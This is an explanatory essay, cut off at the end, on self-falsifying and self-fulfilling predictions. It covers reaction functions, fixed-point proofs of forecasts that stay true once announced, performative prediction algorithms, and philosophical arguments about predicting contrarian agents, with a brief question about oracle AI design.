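# Self-falsifying predictions, and whether an AI's predictions should stay true once announced

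## How announcing a prediction can make it false

A self-falsifying prediction is one that fails because people heard it, and would otherwise have come true. Such predictions are common where forecasts reach the people whose behaviour they describe, as forecasts of prices, traffic and epidemics do. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have written about them for about a century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have since taken up the problem, because many people might act on an accurate AI's predictions.

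For example, someone might write on a card, "You will not think about elephants in the next five minutes," and seal the card in an envelope. The prediction is about a woman reading a newspaper across the room. She seldom thinks about elephants, so it will very probably come true. If the writer reads the card aloud to her instead, she will think about elephants, and the same prediction will be false.

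The phrase "making a prediction" can cover several steps. The writer first forms a forecast. It becomes an *announced prediction* only when it reaches somebody who can affect the outcome, so the card in the envelope is unannounced, and so is a card read aloud in an empty room. The person it reaches may not understand it. If the writer reads the card in a language the woman doesn't know, she goes on reading her newspaper. Belief is a further step, and a prediction can sometimes affect the outcome without it. The woman can think the prediction silly and still think about elephants, whereas a driver who disbelieves a traffic forecast takes his usual road.

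Ortmann, in *But what is ‘Performativity of Science’?*, uses philosophy of language to draw a similar distinction between an assertion and its effects. An epidemiologist who states that each infected person is infecting more than one other has made an assertion, however people respond. If citizens then stay at home, that is an effect of the assertion. Ortmann calls cases "reflexive" when such effects change the thing the claim was about in a way that bears on whether the claim is true. The epidemiologist's statement can be reflexive because it may change the course of the epidemic, whereas classifying Pluto as a planet affects textbooks but not Pluto itself.

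### The basic terms, with numbers

Take the event "she thinks about elephants in the next five minutes". Its *baseline* is its probability if nobody announces any prediction: 2 per cent, say. The *reaction function*, g, gives the probability that the event has after an announcement. If the forecaster announces the probability p, the event then has the probability g(p). Suppose that any mention of elephants raises the probability to 98 per cent. Then g(p) is 98 per cent for every p, and a graph of g is a flat line. (Both figures are only illustrations.)

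Telling someone "you will not think about elephants" amounts to announcing a low probability that she will, such as the baseline of 2 per cent. That figure was right while it stayed in a sealed envelope, but announcing it raised the probability to 98 per cent. The prediction is therefore *self-falsifying*, or "self-defeating", as some writers prefer. The opposite prediction, "you will think about elephants", would almost certainly have failed in the envelope but almost certainly succeeds when she hears it. It is *self-fulfilling* because announcing it makes it come true. A *self-consistent* prediction is an announced probability p that is still right after people have reacted to it. If g(p) is the probability of the event once p has been announced, this means g(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of g. The elephant example has exactly one fixed point, 98 per cent.

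Writers on AI often treat "self-fulfilling" and "self-consistent" as synonyms. For example, *Underspecification of Oracle AI* lists "self-fulfilling prophecies", "self-confirming predictions" and "fixed points" as names for one thing. But a prediction can be self-consistent without being self-fulfilling. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) observed that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. The outcome g(p) therefore equals the baseline whatever prediction p anyone announces. An accurate forecast of the comet's return is self-consistent, but it is not self-fulfilling because the comet would have returned anyway.

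Philosophers began defining these predictions in terms of probability fairly recently. In the 1960s and 1970s they asked whether publication turned a prediction from true to false or from false to true. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, describes how Kopec loosened the definition in 2011, so that publication need only change the probability of the predicted event. This suits social forecasts, where chance nearly always plays some part, but Lowe also finds a weakness in it. Suppose a theory predicts that people will contribute nothing to a shared fund. If those who hear the prediction give 20 per cent of their money and those who do not hear it give about 50 per cent, the announcement has moved people towards the forecast. Yet the probability that everybody gives exactly nothing is close to zero either way, so the announcement has almost no effect by Kopec's measure.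 The problem seems to lie more in the choice of event than in the use of probabilities, since the announcement clearly raises the probability that the average gift falls below 40 per cent.

### Three routes from announcement to failure

**Mention.** In the elephant example, the forecast makes the woman think about elephants simply by mentioning them. This happens whether or not she believes the forecast or cares how it turns out. The stated probability makes no difference either, since "there is a 2 per cent chance that you will think about elephants" makes her think about them just as "a 70 per cent chance" does.

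In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) describes a case of the same kind that involves even less psychology. A scholar predicts how many articles will appear in his field's open journals, which have no editors or peer review. His number would have been exactly right if he had kept it private, but he publishes it in one of those journals, which raises the total by one and makes the prediction wrong. Publishing any other number would also have added one article, so he could have corrected for the effect by adding one to his forecast. The elephant forecaster can make a similar correction by announcing 98 per cent.

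Harel does not count this as the phenomenon worth studying, because on his account people must react to a belief that the prediction gave them. The philosopher Roger Buck had also made belief and action part of his definition in 1963. That restriction makes sense for someone who wants to know what the behaviour of informed people means for scientific method, but it leaves out too much for someone who only wants accurate answers, because a forecast is equally wrong whether its hearers believed it or merely heard it. George Romanos proposed a broader definition in 1973 that covers the elephant example. He asked whether how somebody words and spreads a prediction helps to make it true or false. Later writers considered only the spreading, but the elephant example is a reason to consider the wording too, since a forecast in code would not have affected the woman's thoughts.

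**Adjustment.** People often act to avoid what a forecast describes, or to profit from it. Suppose a radio station forecasts a traffic jam on a bridge at five o'clock. Drivers who believe the forecast leave early or take another route, and the bridge stays clear. Harel uses an example from Buck that is standard in the philosophical literature. An agricultural economist predicts a wheat surplus and a sharp fall in the price. Growers believe him and plant other crops, so there is no surplus, and the price may even rise a little. An investor who buys shares today because they are forecast to rise next week is trying to profit from the forecast, and his purchase also changes the price.

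In these cases, the effect of a forecast depends heavily on the probability it gives. A 95 per cent chance of a jam gives many drivers a reason to change their plans, while a 5 per cent chance gives them none. The effect also depends on credibility, since fewer drivers will change their plans if the station making the forecast has a poor record.

Sometimes people defy a prediction to prove the predictor wrong. A man who is told that he will probably take the lift walks up the stairs instead. If he had been told that he would probably walk, he would have taken the lift. He doesn't have to believe the prediction, and he may not care how he gets upstairs. He only needs to know what was predicted so that he can do the opposite.

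The table gives illustrative figures for all three. The probability of a jam on the bridge is 80 per cent without a forecast and falls by six points for every ten points of probability the forecaster announces. The contrarian takes the lift if the announced probability that he will do so is below 50 per cent, and the stairs otherwise.

| Announced probability | She thinks about elephants | The bridge is jammed | The contrarian takes the lift |
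|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 2% | 80% | 90% |
| 2% | 98% | 79% | 100% |
| 50% | 98% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 98% | 32% | 0% |
| 98% | 98% | 21% | 0% |

The elephant column stays the same after the first row because the announced number does not affect the outcome. In the bridge column, the honest baseline of 80 per cent is badly wrong once drivers have heard it, but an announcement of 50 per cent comes true. Economists proved in the 1950s that such a self-consistent number exists under fairly broad conditions. In the contrarian's column, no announced number comes true, including values between those in the rows.

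### What the white bear experiments measured

The 98 per cent figure for the elephants is invented. The best-known experiments on unwanted thoughts make it look plausible, but they did not measure it. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987) starts from a story about the young Dostoyevsky, who is said to have perplexed his brother for a long while by challenging him not to think of a white bear.

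Their first experiment split 34 students into two groups of 17. Each student sat alone and spoke every passing thought into a tape recorder in five-minute periods. One group was first told *not* to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever it came to mind, then tried to think of it in a second period. The other group did the two tasks in the opposite order. The students who began by suppressing the thought still reported it about six times in five minutes. When then asked to think of the bear, they reported it about 22 times, compared with about 16 for the students who had started with that task. The researchers interpreted this difference as a rebound, in which trying to suppress the thought made it occur more often later.

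A second experiment, with usable recordings from 49 students, repeated the result and added a third group, which the experimenters told to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. When trying to think of the bear, students who did so first reported it about 15 times, those who had first suppressed it about 34 times, and those who had suppressed it with the help of the Volkswagen about 21 times. Thinking of the Volkswagen therefore reduced the rebound, but it did not reliably reduce intrusions during suppression. Those averaged about six per student across the three groups.

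Every student in both experiments had instructions either to think of the bear or not to think of it. No group simply heard somebody mention a white bear and then went on with other things, and no group went without hearing of one. The experiments therefore give neither a baseline nor a value for g. The students also knew that the bear was what the experimenters were counting, which is a strong reason to keep it in mind. (The bell itself was probably not to blame for the rebound. Wegner and colleagues describe a follow-up in which one group had no bell, and the pattern of correlations was much the same.)

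The results do suggest that a cooperative hearer probably couldn't save the prediction, and might make matters worse by trying. Suppose the woman with the newspaper wants the forecaster to be right, so she tries to keep elephants out of her mind. She is then in the position of the students who were suppressing a thought, and they failed more than once a minute on average. If she merely hears the word, the argument for a high figure is close to a matter of definition, because she can hardly understand a sentence about elephants without thinking of them for a moment. Whether a moment is enough depends on how strictly one reads "think about" and on whether the five minutes have already begun.

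### Where the idea comes from

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the problem in his 1928 book on economic forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose*. He argued that a published forecast becomes one of the facts businesses respond to, and he doubted that economists could forecast successfully in public at all.

The usual terms come from Merton. His main example is a fictional bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a *false* account of a situation and becomes true because of the behaviour it prompts. He added that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. He mentioned the self-falsifying case only in a footnote, calling it the "suicidal prophecy", and referred readers to his 1936 paper for the general idea.

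In 1957, as Lowe recounts, the philosopher Karl Popper defined the "Oedipus effect" as "the influence of the prediction on the predicted event", which covers predictions that make themselves true as well as those that make themselves false. He considered whether the effect made precise and objective prediction of social life impossible. The name refers to the Greek king who killed his father while trying to escape a prophecy that he would. As in his story, people may bring about an outcome by acting to avoid it, so adjusting to a forecast does not always falsify it. Others have since given the same idea new names, and the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) mentions "bootstrapped induction" and "Barnesian performativity" among them.

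### The design question

Merton's depositors spread a rumour without working out what it would do. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to estimate g before answering, and its designers would then have to decide what it should do with the estimate. This question is most pressing for an oracle AI, a proposed system that only answers questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* explains that people have proposed such systems because they seem more benign than AIs that carry out their owners' wishes or pursue their own goals.

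An answer is still an announcement if people read it. If asked about the bridge, the system could give the baseline of 80 per cent, but drivers would react and make that figure wrong, perhaps to their own benefit. It could instead give 50 per cent, which would remain accurate, but the bridge would be jammed more often than if it had announced 80 per cent. If asked about the elephants, it could be accurate only by announcing 98 per cent, which would cause the thought it predicted. Should an AI that foresees these effects give only answers that will remain accurate once people read them?

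## When a prediction can be announced and still be true

A forecaster whose announcement changes the traffic can try to allow for that change. Suppose that on a busy Friday the bridge has a 90 per cent chance of a jam if nobody forecasts one, and that every ten points of announced probability still lower that chance by six points. The reaction function is then g(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. If she announces 90 per cent, so many drivers stay away that the chance drops to 36 per cent. If she foresees this and announces 36 per cent instead, more drivers come and the chance is 68.4 per cent. Announcing 68.4 per cent would bring it down to 49 per cent. Each corrected forecast changes the traffic again when she announces it, so it seems to need another correction.

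A forecaster can avoid this regress by solving an equation instead of repeatedly correcting her forecast. Two economists, Grunberg and Modigliani, showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election forecasts that year. Some people had concluded from the regress that social scientists could never make true predictions in public. The forecaster needs to announce a probability p that equals the resulting chance of a jam, 0.9 − 0.6p. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives 1.6p = 0.9, so p is 0.5625. If she announces 56.25 per cent, just enough drivers stay away to lower the chance of a jam from 90 per cent to 56.25 per cent, and her forecast is right.

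### Why such a number exists

A solution also exists for many reaction functions that aren't straight lines like the one in the example. Because g(p) is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1 for every p between 0 and 1. If g is also continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announced figure never makes the probability of the event jump, then at least one p satisfies g(p) = p.

To prove this, let h(p) = g(p) − p be the gap between outcome and announcement. At p = 0 the gap is g(0), which cannot be negative, and at p = 1 it is g(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Since g is continuous, h is too, so by the intermediate value theorem h(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1. At that p, g(p) = p. On a graph, this is where the curve of g meets the diagonal line on which outcome equals announcement. If g falls as p rises, as it does when drivers avoid jams, the curve meets the diagonal only once. If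 g rises with p, there can be several solutions.

The argument works for any quantity with fixed upper and lower limits. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani applied it to the price of a commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. A public forecast affects that expectation, so the actual price depends on the forecast price.

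Simon considered forecasts of a candidate's share of the vote. Suppose that a candidate would win 52 per cent if nobody published a forecast, but that some of her supporters stay at home when she seems safe, so she loses two percentage points for every point by which the forecast puts her above 50 per cent. If the forecast is 52 per cent, she gets 48 per cent and loses the election. If the forecast is about 50.7 per cent, she gets that share and wins.

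Forecasts often cover more than two outcomes. A traffic service might give the probability that each of three routes will be the slowest. The intermediate value theorem no longer suffices, because changing the figure for one route changes the others, and a forecast that is too high for one route may be too low for another. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, instead used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The possible forecasts for three routes form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that a particular route will be slowest. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous function from a solid triangle to itself leaves at least one point where it was. If the function takes each forecast to the probabilities that result from announcing it, that point is a forecast that stays true once announced. The same holds for any finite number of outcomes, with a higher-dimensional shape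 in place of the triangle.

For instance, suppose the baselines for the three routes are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and that each route's probability falls from its baseline by three points for every ten points its forecast is above one third, and rises at the same rate if its forecast is below one third. The forecast that stays true once announced is then about 46, 31 and 23 per cent.

### Correcting step by step

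In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to depend on the corrected forecasts converging. He argued that if each one lands closer to some value than the last, the forecaster eventually reaches a forecast that matches how people respond to it. In their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. It is tempting because the corrections do converge in cases like the Friday forecast, where each correction reverses the error and shrinks it to six tenths of its previous size, so the forecasts approach 56.25 per cent.

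If drivers react more strongly, repeated corrections do not converge. Suppose drivers ignore any forecast up to 40 per cent, which leaves the chance of a jam at 90 per cent. Once the forecast reaches 60 per cent, everybody who can take another route does so, and the chance is 20 per cent. Between those two forecasts, the chance falls by 3.5 points for every point added to the forecast. Because g is continuous, a surviving forecast exists, at about 51.1 per cent. But near that value, each correction makes the error three and a half times larger.

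| Announcement | Friday reaction, starting at 90% | Stronger reaction, starting at 90% | Stronger reaction, starting at 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 90% | 52% |
| 2nd | 36% | 20% | 48% |
| 3rd | 68.4% | 90% | 62% |
| 4th | 49.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 5th | 60.6% | 90% | 90% |
| 6th | 53.6% | 20% | 20% |

A forecaster who began less than one point from the right answer would still end up swinging between 20 and 90 per cent. But the right answer exists, and if she knows g, she can find it in other ways, such as by repeatedly halving the range. An announcement of 50 per cent would be too low and one of 75 per cent too high, so the answer lies between them. She then tries the midpoint, 62.5 per cent, and so on. Six trials, none of which she has to announce, narrow the answer to between 50 and 51.6 per cent.

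Another way is to correct by less. If she starts at 90 per cent and moves only a quarter of the way from each announcement towards its result, her next announcements are 72.5, 59.4, 50.1 and 51.2 per cent. Palacio-Vera found a similar pattern in a model where the hearers do the correcting. Drivers choose between two routes, and each wants the one the others avoid. Traffic swings back and forth forever if they revise their expectations by the whole of their last error, but the swings die away if they revise by only part of it.

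Both ways of finding the number require the forecaster to know g, including how far people will believe her. Palacio-Vera thinks this condition is so demanding that forecasters may never learn the correct public prediction even where one exists. In the Friday example, if half the drivers distrust the forecaster, drivers as a whole are only half as responsive as she thinks, and the true reaction function is 0.9 − 0.3p. Announcing 56.25 per cent then leads to a jam with a probability of about 73 per cent. The forecast that would stay correct once announced is now about 69 per cent.

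### Where no announcement survives

Continuity is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose the highway authority opens an extra lane whenever the forecast chance of a jam, p, is 50 per cent or more. The actual chance is then 90 per cent if p is below 50 per cent, and 20 per cent otherwise. Any forecast below 50 per cent is therefore too low and any other forecast is too high, so no announced forecast can be correct. On a graph, the curve of g jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

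Rules like the highway authority's are common. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of success is below a fixed threshold. A student just below the threshold gets help that a student just above it does not, so a small difference in the prediction may cause a large difference in the result.

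A crowd often has no such jump, even if each of its members does. Suppose that no authority intervenes and each driver has her own threshold. One changes route if the forecast is above 42 per cent, another only if it is above 55 per cent, because some have a good alternative and others would face a long detour. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 40 and 60 per cent, and the chance of a jam falls in proportion to the number who leave, the result is the steep but continuous curve in the table, with its solution at 51.1 per cent. A thousand drivers actually produce a thousand small steps, but each step changes the chance of a jam by only 0.07 of a percentage point, so some announcement is right to within that margin.

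When a forecast is about one person, g isn't smoothed by averaging over many people. If he switches at one definite figure, g may jump across the diagonal, leaving no forecast that stays true once announced, as with the man who takes the stairs to prove the forecaster wrong. If his choice is partly random and its probability shifts gradually with the forecast, g is continuous and at least one forecast stays true once announced.

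There can also be no forecast that stays true once announced if forecasters are limited in which probabilities they may announce. Suppose the radio station may say only "there will be a jam" or "there will be no jam", and drivers treat these as forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent. On the busy Friday, the first announcement makes the chance of a jam 30 per cent, and the second leaves it at 90 per cent. Either announcement will probably be wrong, although "56.25 per cent" would have been exactly right. The proof assumes that forecasters can announce any probability from 0 to 1, but a yes-or-no forecast allows only 0 or 1.

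Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a less obvious failure when he took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of people trading under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later made the more cautious claim that in most cases where announcing a prediction would make it false, at least one correct prediction exists.

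### The true answer about elephants

The theorem applies easily to the woman with the newspaper. Her reaction function is flat, and therefore continuous, because the probability is 98 per cent whatever the forecaster announces. So 98 per cent is the announcement that stays true once made. If the forecaster may only say yes or no, "you will" is very probably true.

Every version of "You will not" becomes false once he says it, because every version mentions elephants. His true answer therefore describes a situation that the answer itself created, and it gives no information about what she was likely to think before he spoke. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number that stays true once announced will be close to the baseline. The two are 34 points apart on the busy Friday and 96 points apart here, where the baseline is 2 per cent.

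### The dispute of 1982

Almost thirty years after Simon's paper, the philosophy journal *Inquiry* published two attacks on it, together with a four-page reply by Simon. In one, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to treat his variables as continuous. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish any fact about society, even that something is possible. He thought the proof was redundant too, since everybody knew from experience that public election forecasts could come true.

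The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the first of these objections in a 1998 letter to a newspaper, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He and Aubert are right that votes come in whole numbers, but in an electorate of a million, one vote changes the result by only one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If few voters switch at the same forecast, some announcement will be right to within a few votes, which is accurate enough for any pollster. A person's probability of voting can also change smoothly, even though she either votes or doesn't. The objection does matter for a committee of five, or for one person with a fixed rule, because a single switch can make g jump across the diagonal.

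Aubert's point about experience is weaker than it looks. Hardly anybody may have reacted to the public forecasts that came true, so their success doesn't show that a true forecast is possible when reactions are strong, which is what people doubted.

The other attack was more philosophical. Øfsti and Østerberg's *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argued that Simon's use of Brouwer was misplaced and that the burden of his proof was "protosociological" rather than mathematical, by which they seem to mean that it rests on assumptions about how people behave. This agrees with Aubert's doubt about what mathematics can establish, and it seems correct as far as it goes. The theorem assumes that g is continuous, and only a study of voters can show whether it is.

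An even more basic assumption is that a stable g exists at all. If voters learn that pollsters adjust their figures, they may respond differently to the same forecast at the next election, and the old curve will no longer be accurate. Simon's argument refutes the claim that people's reactions *by themselves* make true public forecasts impossible, but it is no reason to think that a forecaster can make one in any particular election.

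Øfsti and Østerberg also objected that the debate treated people's access to knowledge about their own society as a marginal irregularity. The traffic example supports them, since a reaction that moves the right answer from 90 to 56 per cent is hardly marginal. Aubert went on to complain more broadly, in the 1984 essay introduced in *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*, that social scientists envied the success of mathematics in physics and that academics could silence a colleague by citing a deep theorem.

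Another objection, from Velupillai's *Reappraising Fix-Point Formalizations of Rational Expectations Equilibria*, is that the fixed-point proofs leave out the regress that made the problem interesting. Velupillai is writing about economic theories in which people's expectations must match what happens, and he proposes replacing the topology in the proofs with recursion theory, the mathematical study of what can be computed. Brouwer's theorem can show that some forecast will stay true once announced, but it doesn't give a way to find that forecast.

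### Finding surviving forecasts from data

Machine-learning researchers have studied that gap as *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. They usually assume that nobody knows g. A company releases a model, people react to its predictions, and the company retrains the model on the new data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service that predicts the fastest way home from a concert; the crowd then takes that route and congests it. Retraining after each such failure is the same step-by-step correction, done with data. It is guaranteed to converge only if the reaction is smooth and weak enough.

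Perdomo found a method that works without this condition. In his set-up, a forecaster sees some facts about a case, such as a student's past grades, and announces a prediction p. The outcome y, such as whether the student graduates, depends on those facts and on p in a way the forecaster doesn't know. She sees only the outcome that follows each announcement.

Perdomo asks that a forecaster's predictions be right on average, both overall and in every group on a list drawn up in advance. The list might include students with poor attendance, or students whose predicted chance was high. He writes each group as a function c(x, p) of the facts x and the prediction p, which gives weight to the cases that belong to the group. If y is the outcome, the average of c(x, p)(y − p) must be close to zero for every c on the list. This is a stricter form of calibration, which means agreement between stated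 probabilities and observed frequencies.

His method borrows algorithms designed for a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. Whatever the opponent does, these algorithms keep the total error in each group growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average error shrinks towards zero. People who react to a prediction can't cause more error than an opponent who is trying to make it fail. After enough rounds, the forecaster keeps all the prediction rules the algorithm used and picks one at random for each new case.

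One of these algorithms, K29, does not need g to be continuous. Before each prediction, it computes a weighted sum of its past errors for every candidate p, giving more weight to errors from similar cases and predictions. A positive sum means that similar predictions have been too low. If the sum is positive at p = 1, the algorithm announces 1, and if it is negative at p = 0, it announces 0. Otherwise it announces a p at which the sum is zero. Such a p exists by the intermediate value theorem, as in the 1954 argument, but here only the algorithm's own sum of errors must be continuous. Its designer can ensure this even if the drivers or students react abruptly to small changes in the prediction.

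The computation is about as cheap as ordinary machine learning, and the limit Perdomo proves for the error halves each time the forecaster collects four times as many cases. It can still require a lot of data. For a list of 100 groups, his formula limits the error to about 0.2 after ten thousand cases and 0.02 after a million, with 95 per cent confidence. (These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller.)

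His result has its own assumptions. The outcome must lie within fixed limits. The prediction may change the outcome but not the facts the forecaster started from, such as a student's past grades. People must keep reacting in the same way to the same prediction. The forecaster must be able to announce many predictions and watch what happens, which is easier with daily traffic than with a presidential election. She must also choose some of her predictions at random.

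In the example of the highway authority's extra lane, no single announcement was right, but the forecaster can choose at random between two. Suppose she announces 49.9 per cent on three days in seven, chosen at random, and 50 per cent on the other four. Jams then have a 90 per cent chance on the first kind of day and a 20 per cent chance on the second, which averages 50 per cent. Her forecasts look almost perfect over a year even though each one is badly wrong, and a driver who noticed the difference between 49.9 and 50 could predict jams much better.

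Perdomo's guarantee for K29 covers only groups defined by functions that are continuous in p, and these cannot separate two forecasts this close together. The highway authority does separate them, which is why the trick is needed. These forecasts are therefore accurate in a weaker sense than the 56.25 per cent forecast for the busy Friday, where g(p) = p held for the number drivers heard.

Perdomo shows that forecasts can meet his standard and still be nearly useless. In his example, the event's probability is one point above the announced figure if that figure is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. Again, no single figure is right once announced. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and a figure slightly above it can pass every continuous test to any desired accuracy, but her forecasts are no more informative than a forecast of 50 per cent for a coin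 toss. If she always announced 0 instead, she would be right 99 times in 100, because people in this example respond in a way that keeps the probability within one point of her forecast.

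## Predicting a person who does the opposite of what is predicted

If a man chooses between the lift and the stairs to prove a forecaster wrong, no prediction the forecaster announces to him will be right. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about such people, mainly to find out whether science could ever predict everything a person does.

### Askell's prediction machine

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts with 99 per cent accuracy what people will do next. One test subject, Bob, is a rebel. If someone tells him there is at least a 50 per cent chance that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if they tell him the chance is lower, he does. The machine is 99 per cent accurate about Bob too, as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do next if they show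 him its prediction.

Suppose the machine announces the probability that Bob will press a button. If it announces a figure below 50 per cent, such as 30, he presses the button, so the right answer was 100 per cent and the announcement was more than 50 points too low. If it announces 50 per cent or more, he doesn't press it, so the right answer was 0 and the announcement was at least 50 points too high. The smallest possible error is 50 points, which occurs when the machine announces exactly 50 per cent. The machine's excellent record doesn't help, because it comes from questions where the answer could not affect what Bob did.

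Askell traces the trouble to three assumptions about a predicting process, f, and a rebellious process, g:

- *Prediction*: f always produces an accurate prediction of what any process will do.
- *Rebellion*: whenever g receives a prediction of its own behaviour, it does something else.
- *Co-implementation*: somebody can actually run g with f's prediction as its input.

Suppose that Co-implementation holds and Bob, who is g, receives f's prediction about him. If the prediction is "he will press the button", then by Rebellion he doesn't press it. If it is "he will not press the button", he presses it. Either way the prediction is false, which contradicts Prediction. If f never produces an answer, it has failed to predict Bob accurately, which also contradicts Prediction. At least one of the three assumptions must therefore be wrong.

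The proof that no program can solve the halting problem has the same structure. The problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could always do this. A programmer could then write another program, D, which runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H outputs "it stops" and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist. Here people reject the counterpart of Prediction, because anyone who had H could build D from it with a few extra lines. Askell notes that people usually reject Rebellion instead in the grandfather paradox, and conclude that a time traveller could not kill his own grandfather.

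Rejecting Rebellion is hard to defend in Bob's case, since doing the opposite of what a screen displays takes no unusual powers. Rejecting Co-implementation would mean that something always prevents the experiment, perhaps because the machine breaks down every time, and we have no independent reason to expect that. Askell is therefore inclined to give up Prediction. She concludes that full information about a free agent may not always be enough to predict what he will do, even if he never decides at random. She doesn't find this very worrying, because the failures occur where the prediction affects what the agent does.

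Askell's argument bears on an older dispute about whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that they cannot, but James Joyce and Alan Hájek disagreed. Joyce added that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Askell replies that someone who enjoys defying predictions has a reason to take them into account.

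### Whether a prediction of my choice binds me

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, the brain researcher Donald MacKay considers a man choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. An observer with complete knowledge of the man's brain could perhaps work out which he will choose. But if she tells him her prediction, his brain is no longer in the state she based it on, and he can decide again. MacKay thought that this separated voluntary actions from involuntary ones, since a man about to sneeze will still sneeze after reading a prediction that he will.

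MacKay also argued that an observer who tried to allow for the effect of her prediction would face an endless regress. Grunberg and Modigliani answered this regress in 1954, and it doesn't rule out a correct prediction. If the man likes porridge and doesn't mind being predictable, "you will choose porridge" is true both before and after he hears it. The observer fails when the man is ready to do the opposite of what she predicts, but many people choosing breakfast have no wish to do that.

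MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, conceded part of this. If reading a description of his own breathing rate will excite a man, a scientist can calculate the effect and write a description that will be correct once the man has read it. MacKay denied that this could work for the part of the brain that takes in the description. A description of that part as it was before the man read it would be out of date as soon as he believed it. The scientist would be right to believe it as long as he kept it to himself, but the man would be wrong to believe it. MacKay concluded that such a description was not "the truth", because the truth is something that anyone would be right to believe.

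His later paper *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) compares such predictions with predictions of eclipses. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data is logically committed to accepting the date they calculate. In MacKay's view, the man at breakfast is not logically committed to accepting a prediction of what he will choose, even if he accepts all the science behind it.

MacKay is right that the man need not resign himself to eating porridge, but it is much less clear that the observer's secret prediction is therefore not true. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, object that MacKay's definition does not let a prediction's truth depend on whether anybody reveals it, although revealing it is one of the causes of what happens next. It seems simpler to say that the secret prediction is true but would have been false if the observer had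 announced it.

### Defying a prediction that nobody announces

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping a prediction secret might not solve the observer's problem, because the person may be able to work it out himself. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver after reading his record reveals a prediction without stating it. The driver may then take more care and prove the agent wrong.

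Scriven called a person "contrapredictive" if he cares more about falsifying a prediction than about which option he gets. If the best option is worth six points more to him than the worst, defying the predictor must be worth more than six. Suppose that such a person knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information implied that he would turn his head left, he would discover this and turn it right, so the information would have implied something false. Scriven concluded that accurate information about such a person cannot imply any prediction of his choice, so the predictor cannot make one even in secret.

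Scriven used an experiment on himself to answer the possible objection that he could not disobey a predictor who knew everything about him. Somebody guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he does the opposite. An all-knowing psychologist would have had to predict one or the other, so each guess has one chance in two of matching her prediction for that round. Scriven defies all the guesses, and after ten rounds the chance that none of them matched her prediction is less than one in a thousand.

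Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in the main argument. Scriven assumed that the predictor and the person avoiding her could both finish their calculations. To predict him, she must work out what his calculations about her will lead him to do, and he must in turn reproduce all of hers. If each needs at least one more step of calculation than the other has available, they cannot both finish. Suppose she has 1,000 steps and he has 900. She finishes and he doesn't, so he cannot find out which prediction to defy, and hers comes true. If the numbers are reversed, she has to guess.

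So any avoider may be predictable by a powerful enough predictor, even though a powerful enough avoider may escape any particular predictor. This is weaker than Scriven's claim that some person could be unpredictable by every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson also considered giving the avoider unlimited time, but if the predictor has unlimited time too and the two cannot both finish, they calculate forever.

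They rejected an easier solution, in which the predictor makes a prediction and then reverses it. If the avoider can reproduce her whole calculation, he also reproduces that reversal and any further ones, and defies whatever she settles on.

Their reply does not help a predictor who announces her answer, because Bob needs almost no calculation to defy a prediction shown on a screen. Rummens and Cuypers explicitly require the prediction to appear at a fixed time, a definite interval before the person acts. More computing power lets the machine reach its answer sooner, but Bob still has that interval to do the opposite.

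### A book that its reader fails to refute

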